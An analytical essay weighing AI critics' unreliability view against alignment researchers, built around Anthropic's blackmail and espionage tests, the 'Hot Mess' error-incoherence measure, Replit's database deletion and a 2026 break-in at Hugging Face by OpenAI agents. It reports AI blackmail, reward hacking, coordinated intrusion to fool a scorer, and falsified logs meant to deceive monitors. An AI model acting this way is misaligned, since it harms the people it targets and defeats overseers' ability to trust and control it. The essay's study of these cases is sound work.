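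A model might also behave differently if it classifies a situation as a likely test. In 500 further runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs it classified as real (21% of the total) and in 6.5% of those it classified as tests (65% of the total). This suggests that the tests may understate the problem, although a model's written reasoning isn't a dependable guide to what produced its behaviour.

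Marcus treats the results as proof of poor control but rejects the idea that models have motives. He writes that models "don't really lie, because they don't really have intentions", and that no model wants to kill anyone. He says they put words together to suit the context, but that a model with no wish to kill can still issue an instruction that would kill someone if carried out.

Marcus's denial separates him from alignment researchers less than he implies. Langosco and colleagues can identify a wrong aim from behaviour alone, and Kyle would be in just as much danger if the model cancelling his rescue had no inner wish to harm him. Marcus disputes the explanation for the behaviour, saying that Claude doesn't really understand its instructions and can't keep to them.

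The tests only partly support that. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its espionage rate from 96% to 75%, so the instructions had some effect, but not enough. "Unpredictable" also poorly describes a model that did the same thing in 96 runs out of 100 and never did it in the control runs. The word better describes the differences between scenarios. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone over its replacement alone, yet it almost always leaked the blueprints when its goal conflicted with the company's.

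### Could anyone stop it?

Marcus also wrote that nobody in the industry had a clue how to stop this behaviour. Less than a year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic had largely stopped it in the original tests.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), this reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI behaved well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. The researchers got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text by using conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma.

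The Anthropic researchers' explanation of the blackmail resembles Marcus's. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to patterns in its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved machines. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and hadn't covered agents with tools. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. Marcus had likewise written that models repeat what people have said in similar contexts.

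Anthropic's companion post, *Teaching Claude Why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the evaluation. Anthropic is describing its own models' results on its own test, and Kutasov and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on that test alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Its good behaviour was brittle in the same way that critics say models' abilities are.

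Marcus was therefore wrong that nobody could stop the blackmail, but he can still reasonably argue that nobody has a general fix. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other serious misconduct in simulations of newer models from several developers.

### Narayanan, Kapoor and Mitchell

The Princeton team of Rabanser and colleagues, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, treats reliability and alignment as separate. They use "safety" to mean only that an agent's failures do limited damage, and they don't measure whether the agent has good values. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals that its user doesn't share.

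The blackmail tests show how this could happen. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. If each run is scored on whether the model blackmailed him, the Princeton formula gives a consistency score of (2 × 0.96 − 1)² = 0.85 out of a possible 1. The separate safety score might reflect the blackmail, but only if someone had included a rule against it and the AI judge recognised the breach.

Mitchell agrees with Marcus about many of the symptoms. In her newsletter, she introduced her last column for *Science* under the title *Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing*. The column, which also appeared in Chinese as *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎* (Mitchell, 2025), describes a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website and received perfectly formatted but invented figures. In another example, ChatGPT falsely assured a writer that it had read every word of her essays. Marcus's essay appears to include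 the same conversation.

Mitchell is wary of treating models as agents. In The Yale Review, she discusses scholars who regard them as cultural and social technologies, like libraries, markets and bureaucracies, that let people use knowledge others have built up. She thinks the choice of metaphor affects the law. Governments that see AI as a tool might regulate its uses, as they do with medical devices and cars, while those that see it as an agent that could go rogue might limit the computing power available for training or demand evidence that a system won't deceive people.

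The metaphor is a useful warning against inventing motives for AI, but it doesn't resolve the alignment worry. A bureaucracy has no mind, but it can meet every target and still defeat their purpose, much as the cleaning robot does. A library is also a poor comparison for a program that has an email account and can act without approval.

### Did the critics move quietly?

Some critics have openly taken up the alignment researchers' worries. Marcus signed the open letter of March 2023 that called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He cited Anthropic's tests under his own name, and co-wrote a paper on AGI with Bengio, who has warned about AI risk for years. Marcus still had a low opinion of the technology when he signed the letter. Someone who thinks a machine is poorly understood and badly controlled has reason to want a pause, whether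 or not it is close to human intelligence.

Mitchell has been just as open about her doubts, and Bender and Hanna have publicly rejected the whole idea of rogue AI. If critics changed anything quietly, it was how they used the evidence. Marcus took results that Anthropic presented as signs of misalignment and offered them as further proof of his longstanding claim that language models don't understand what people tell them. He could broaden his case this way and didn't have to change his diagnosis.

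### Which remedies help with both problems?

Some remedies work whatever the cause of a failure. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require agents to reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before leaving a trial, report and study incidents as the aviation industry does, and hold agents that act without human approval to higher standards. Incident reports are the most widely useful of these, because a company can record that an agent deleted a database long before anyone knows why. A minimum score for consistency does much less against a wrong aim, since a system can pursue a wrong aim very consistently.

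Both groups warn that developers could defeat such thresholds by training models to pass the test. Rabanser and colleagues say this could create a false sense of security. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like those in their own test reduced misconduct on that test but not in other assessments, which made the remaining misconduct harder to detect.

Marcus sets out four choices for society. It can hope that more data will produce wisdom and honesty, suspend language models or some of their uses until someone solves the problems, make companies answer for major harms, or look for a different kind of AI. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent harm whatever its cause, but it works best for harms they could afford to pay for. Marcus doubts that the United States will impose it soon, and points out that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have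 made companies accountable for catastrophic harm.

He puts his hope in new architectures that are more transparent and better at following human instructions. He and Davis wanted much the same remedy in 2019, but he now treats control as being as important as common sense. If the remedy worked, it would help with both problems. Better understanding alone wouldn't be enough, because a more accurate model of the world would make a clumsy agent more competent but would also help an agent with the wrong aim achieve it. Following instructions to the letter wouldn't be enough either, because the cleaning robot did exactly what its score rewarded.

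Alignment research has the opposite limitation, since training that stops an agent from blackmailing people doesn't make it better at sums. But the two fields share the problem of getting what a system learns in training to carry over to new situations. More varied training levels helped the CoinRun agent, and more varied training helped Claude, so progress on generalisation could help both fields.

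Slower development would give people more time to work on either problem. Marcus doesn't think waiting would obviously be a mistake, but he sees no chance of slowing the race. Slowing deployment might be enough for someone worried mainly about unreliability, because an unreliable system does little harm until somebody uses it. Someone who fears a system that could escape control has more reason to worry about the training stage.

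### Agreement on measures without agreement on danger

In April 2025, two groups published opposing forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI automating AI research and rapidly becoming superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three of the *AI 2027* authors. The paper grew out of a workshop where members of both groups looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

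The signatories agree that AI alignment is unsolved, that systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They therefore conclude that nobody should give AI enough power to cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned. They oppose letting current systems control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and public information about safety tests and incidents.

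Narayanan and Kapoor accept that misalignment already exists, and the *AI 2027* team accepts a large part of the restated critique for the next few years. All the signatories wrote that even at the end of 2029, AI might not be able to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't send the customer to London by accident, whereas they suggest an AI system might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then lie that it had finished. They expect AI to be useful where a person can reasonably check its work, but think it may still be unfit for settings that require high assurance.

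They disagree about how soon "strong AGI" could arrive, which the statement defines as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top human experts but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, and the other two *AI 2027* authors gave 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need a long process of learning from the real world, and expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

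*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's statement of the *AI 2027* side, predicts that AI will start improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years and eventually gain abilities that make the normal-technology side's calculations irrelevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

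They can still agree on many measures because those measures don't depend on the reason for a failure. If nobody lets an AI system control a power station, it can't shut the station down by mistake or on purpose. Someone who expects gradual progress and someone who expects an intelligence explosion can both support that rule, as well as audits that might show which of them is right. None of the statement's eleven points calls for a general pause, and one says the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

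The agreement weakens as systems become more capable. Kapoor and colleagues all think that methods of control besides alignment can help with today's AI. But *AI 2027* expects those methods to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so it treats solving alignment as extremely important. It also accepts that giving AI important responsibilities might eventually make sense, once someone has rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain part of people's work.

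## Can evidence tell an unreliable system from a misaligned one?

A rule that keeps AI out of power stations works whatever causes the failures, but a developer who wants to repair a system has to know whether it is unreliable or pursuing the wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to measure the difference. The team did most of the research in the summer of 2025 under an Anthropic fellowship programme. The paper builds on an idea that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023, that the more intelligent something is, the more it becomes a "hot mess" whose behaviour is hard to describe as the pursuit of a single goal.

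### Splitting error in two

The method is to put the same question to a model many times and compare the answers. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, it has what statisticians call bias. If its answers scatter, it has variance. The researchers use a standard formula,

error = bias² + variance,

and define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

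error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

A score of 0 means the model does the same wrong thing every time. A score of 1 means its average behaviour is right and every error is a departure from that average. Hägele and colleagues liken the first case to misalignment and the second to an industrial accident.

Their main results use a version of the formula based on logarithms of probabilities, but they report similar patterns with squared error, which is easier to calculate by hand. If a question has four options and A is right, the right answer becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and an answer of B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of one attempt is the sum of the squared differences between the attempt and the right answer, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Bias² is the same sum for the average of all the attempts, and variance is the average error minus bias².

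A model that picks at random among four options has an average answer of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so its bias² is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. It is wrong three times in four, and each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so its average error is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The remaining 0.75, half of the error, is variance.

| How the model answers | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
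| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| At random among the four | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, errors spread evenly | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the third row is much better than the one that guesses. Its variance is only a quarter as large, but its error-incoherence is nearly twice as high because its bias has fallen proportionally more. Error-incoherence measures the mix of errors rather than their number, so it can rise as a system improves, as the researchers themselves point out.

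A high error-incoherence score can't rule out a wrong aim that governs only a minority of runs. The model in the last row makes the same mistake whenever it errs, yet it scores 0.9, because the formula counts an occasional error as variance even when the error is always the same. If blackmail is the only error that counts, Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate in Anthropic's tests gives a score of 0.04, and its 37% rate under stricter instructions gives 0.63. The stricter instructions made the blackmail rarer but no more accidental.

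### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. They used multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), a benchmark in which an agent fixes real software faults (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Unless they say otherwise, they collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of examples before each question and asked it three times with each set.

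On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which of the software's automatic tests each attempt passed and compared that result with a perfect score. On multiple-choice questions, they let the leading models give a probability for each option, so a model could express doubt instead of guessing.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, it also rose as agents took more actions. Because harder questions tend to take more reasoning, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly less consistent.

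Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4, perhaps because the extra reasoning lets a model correct its own mistakes. Averaging several answers from o4-mini also helped. As expected from theory, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten would leave about a tenth of it, while bias stayed the same. Averaging suits exam questions better than agents, because an agent's actions, such as deleting a file, can't be averaged across attempts.

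The effect of model size depended on the experiment. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, bigger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

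The third piece of evidence was Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey. Five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, but the six coherence rankings differed widely from one another.

In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues take all this as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an aim nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but starts reading French poetry while the reactor melts down. If models rarely invent aims of their own, they argue, alignment researchers should worry relatively more about the aims that developers train into models by mistake, including through reward hacking.

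### Objections and replies

Readers from the alignment community attacked the study soon after it appeared, many of them objecting to the word "incoherence" because it ordinarily describes an agent that can't stick to a plan. Under the study's measure, a model can be highly incoherent even if it is almost never wrong, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Varied behavior isn't necessarily a sign of confusion either, since a skilled poker player has to vary her play.

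One of the researchers largely accepted this. He said he would rather call the measure something like "cross-sample error-consistency" and that parts of the text had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The team then revised the blog post, which now refers to incoherence in errors and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

Another objection was that the abstract emphasised the settings in which larger models were less coherent, although coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments that tested it. The reply was that two of the three main comparisons, the survey and the small networks, do show incoherence rising with ability, and that the study's claim is only that scale doesn't reliably remove incoherence. That narrower claim is fair, but the objection is stronger than the reply, because those two comparisons rely on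 people's opinions and a toy problem, while the one that used real language models gave a mixed result.

The finding about length is firmer. Some readers thought it trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes, but more mistakes don't automatically increase variance's share of the error. In the four-option example, if a model's errors are evenly spread, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25% lowers its error-incoherence from 0.93 to 0.5.

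A subtler version of the objection is that a short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of how the question is built, whatever model is answering. This version is harder to answer because comparing long and short attempts at the same question can't rule it out.

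Others complained that the study merges failures with different causes. An agent on a long job may lose track of an instruction it read at the start. It may never look for a fact that would have stopped it. Or it may have all the relevant information and still choose badly. Two proposed tests are to repeat the crucial instruction just before the agent acts and to give it an easy way to ask for more information. If neither changes what it does, a wrong aim becomes a more likely explanation.

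Bias is equally ambiguous evidence of misalignment, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer may simply share a common misconception. A system that behaves well whenever people measure it poses a further problem. The researchers replied that such a system would count as biased because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. But the measurements would show that bias only if the system produced the outcome while being measured, which a careful deceiver would avoid.

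The researchers acknowledge the study's most important limit. They divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe their tasks contained little of the second gap. Where developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect this gap to make up most of the error as models improve, because better training shrinks the rest. So the results apply best when a model has the right target, but the most serious incident of 2026 began with agents pursuing the wrong one.

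### One deleted database

Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database against instructions. Hägele and colleagues cite this as an example of a failure that seems random and serves no coherent goal. According to Fortune's headline, the agent then apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". The apology is little help in finding the cause, because a model trained on human text would probably write one after any disaster.

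The database deletion happened once, and no one can calculate a variance from one attempt. It looks like an accident, since it's hard to see what aim it could have served, but an agent that has learned to finish its task regardless of the damage might also delete a database that was blocking it.

An investigator could distinguish unreliability from misalignment by restoring the system to its earlier state and running the agent thirty times. If it deletes the database twice and makes various other mistakes in the remaining runs, that would fit an accident. If it deletes the data whenever doing so clears an obstacle, but not otherwise, a wrong aim is the better explanation. Repeating the instruction just before the deletion step would show whether the agent had merely lost track of it.

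### The break-in at Hugging Face

There is far more evidence about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spend six days on site studying the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

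OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had mistakenly received a task that nobody could solve as set. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

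The two reports differ slightly over what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it into passing them. The second account is more convincing because many agents were already sure their task was impossible. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass by illegitimate means, and their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

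OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. In one earlier exercise, an agent had to recreate hidden software by testing how it responded. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. The company's reviews found that, over the training runs behind the incident, agents had increasingly cheated in this way and explored parts of the system they had no legitimate reason to enter. The training had rewarded something the developers didn't want, which is the sort of bias that Hägele and colleagues had set aside.

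### Cheating on a test, or a step towards takeover?

In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, written in July, Marcus was somewhat reassured because, he said, the system had only tried to cheat on a test and hadn't set its own goal or tried to seize control of the world. He stressed that OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. But he also called the incident a wake-up call, predicted more like it, and wanted the industry to slow down.

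Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, went further. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he said the agent hadn't gone rogue, because it "was asked to do something, and it did it". Both parts of his reason were wrong. OpenAI had asked for an attack that used a particular weakness in a particular program, and the agents never found a general way past the scorer during the days that Wijk and colleagues examined.

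In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the computer scientist John Thickstun dismissed the affair as mainly a public-relations story meant to show investors how powerful OpenAI's technology is. OpenAI may well benefit from that impression, but Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI publicly admitted its part in it, and outside investigators have read the agents' messages.

Alignment researchers were much more alarmed, especially after the investigators' report came out in August. Cotra, one of its three authors, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). She wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026),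 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that events had matched his community's predictions on more levels than he had expected.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written a popular summary about "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed with the consciousness researcher Anil Seth that Patel's language was dangerously misleading. Seth still accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies must contain and test them better.

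Much of this dispute is about words and forecasts. Marcus and Cotra can agree that the agents were trying to get a passing mark by cheating. Marcus finds that reassuring because the system hadn't invented the goal, but alignment researchers have never thought that a system must invent its goal to be dangerous. The robot that covers up mess, for example, doesn't invent its goal. Cotra worries about how much the agents could do for such a petty aim. Narayanan and Kapoor had little reason to be surprised either, because eight months earlier they had signed a joint statement that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

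OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, a description that fits the evidence better than "unreliable" does.

### Repetition, coordination, concealment and persistence

A repeated error is weaker evidence of a wrong aim than it seems. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Counting joining as the only error, and each agent as one attempt at the same task, gives these agents an error-incoherence of about 0.1, which looks like misalignment. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% attacked Hugging Face, and error-incoherence for the whole group would be above 0.96, which looks like an accident.

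Neither figure is a proper use of the measure, because the agents had different tasks and persuaded one another to join, so they weren't independent attempts. But the contrast shows how much the verdict can depend on which attempts an investigator counts. The circumstances in which the behaviour occurs are more informative. The attack grew out of tasks that agents couldn't pass honestly, much as the models in Anthropic's tests blackmailed the executive only when they faced a threat or a conflict of goals. There is no reason to expect random errors to cluster around such tasks.

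Coordination is harder to explain as error, because the contributions of different agents have to fit together. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that might ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. Those volunteers can't have been pursuing only their own marks. Some had little to lose, because they had little working time left or believed they were already disqualified. Wijk and colleagues also found a general tendency to help other agents. OpenAI suspects that this tendency came from training in which agents earned rewards by working together.

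But agents that work together can also share mistakes. These agents believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and fail anyone who had obtained the answer improperly, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce answers that the scorer would have accepted. They didn't use them, and spent days trying to defeat the nonexistent safeguard. They also quarrelled, duplicated work and crashed some of their own machines. The agents had a wrong aim and pursued it badly, so a single incident can support both the alignment researchers and the critics.

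Concealment is the clearest evidence of an aim, since an agent that hides something has to predict what a checker will look for. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators read showed a clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% managed it in places, though only in small trials. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its own graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the records that OpenAI had given them.

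In the cases the investigators saw, whenever the agents explained their tampering, they were trying to trick the automatic scorer, not people. They also discussed their plans openly in reasoning that OpenAI could read. This makes it less likely that they were hiding a larger plan from their makers, but the reassurance is limited because a falsified record can mislead a person just as easily.

Persistence fits either explanation. An agent that keeps repeating the same failing command is stuck, but these agents kept changing their methods in pursuit of the same end, as a person with a firm aim does. Developers also reward this behavior, since an agent that gives up early is little use on a long job. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the forbidden project as tasks got harder and as they reasoned more. In the study by Hägele and colleagues, longer reasoning made errors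 less consistent, but here it drew more agents into the same project. The results are compatible because the study's tasks offered a model little to gain by cheating.

### What an investigator would need

Much less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do. That description fits both an agent that edits the wrong folder because it has lost track of its instructions and one that takes a password without permission because it needs it to finish the job. The word "reliably" doesn't settle the matter, since a misaligned system may also stray only occasionally. To classify the case, an outsider would need to know whether the model strayed mostly when straying helped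 it succeed.

Even the Hugging Face investigators couldn't answer some of the most important questions. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also couldn't run the internal model that had led the attack. METR had asked for this kind of access in its proposal for such inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

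The team also had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. Wijk said the agents' own reasoning often swayed its analysis, which he called "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The team saw no sign that the model had lied to them but doubted they would have noticed if it had. Greenblatt expects later investigations to be harder because he thinks future models may have reason to sabotage them.

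OpenAI has since repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to break into its infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. If the agents had strayed because they couldn't tell what was off limits, this change would probably have made less difference. An outside team with access to the model could go further by giving agents an impossible task and letting them report that it is impossible without losing points. Agents that still broke in would be doing so for some reason other than to pass the test.
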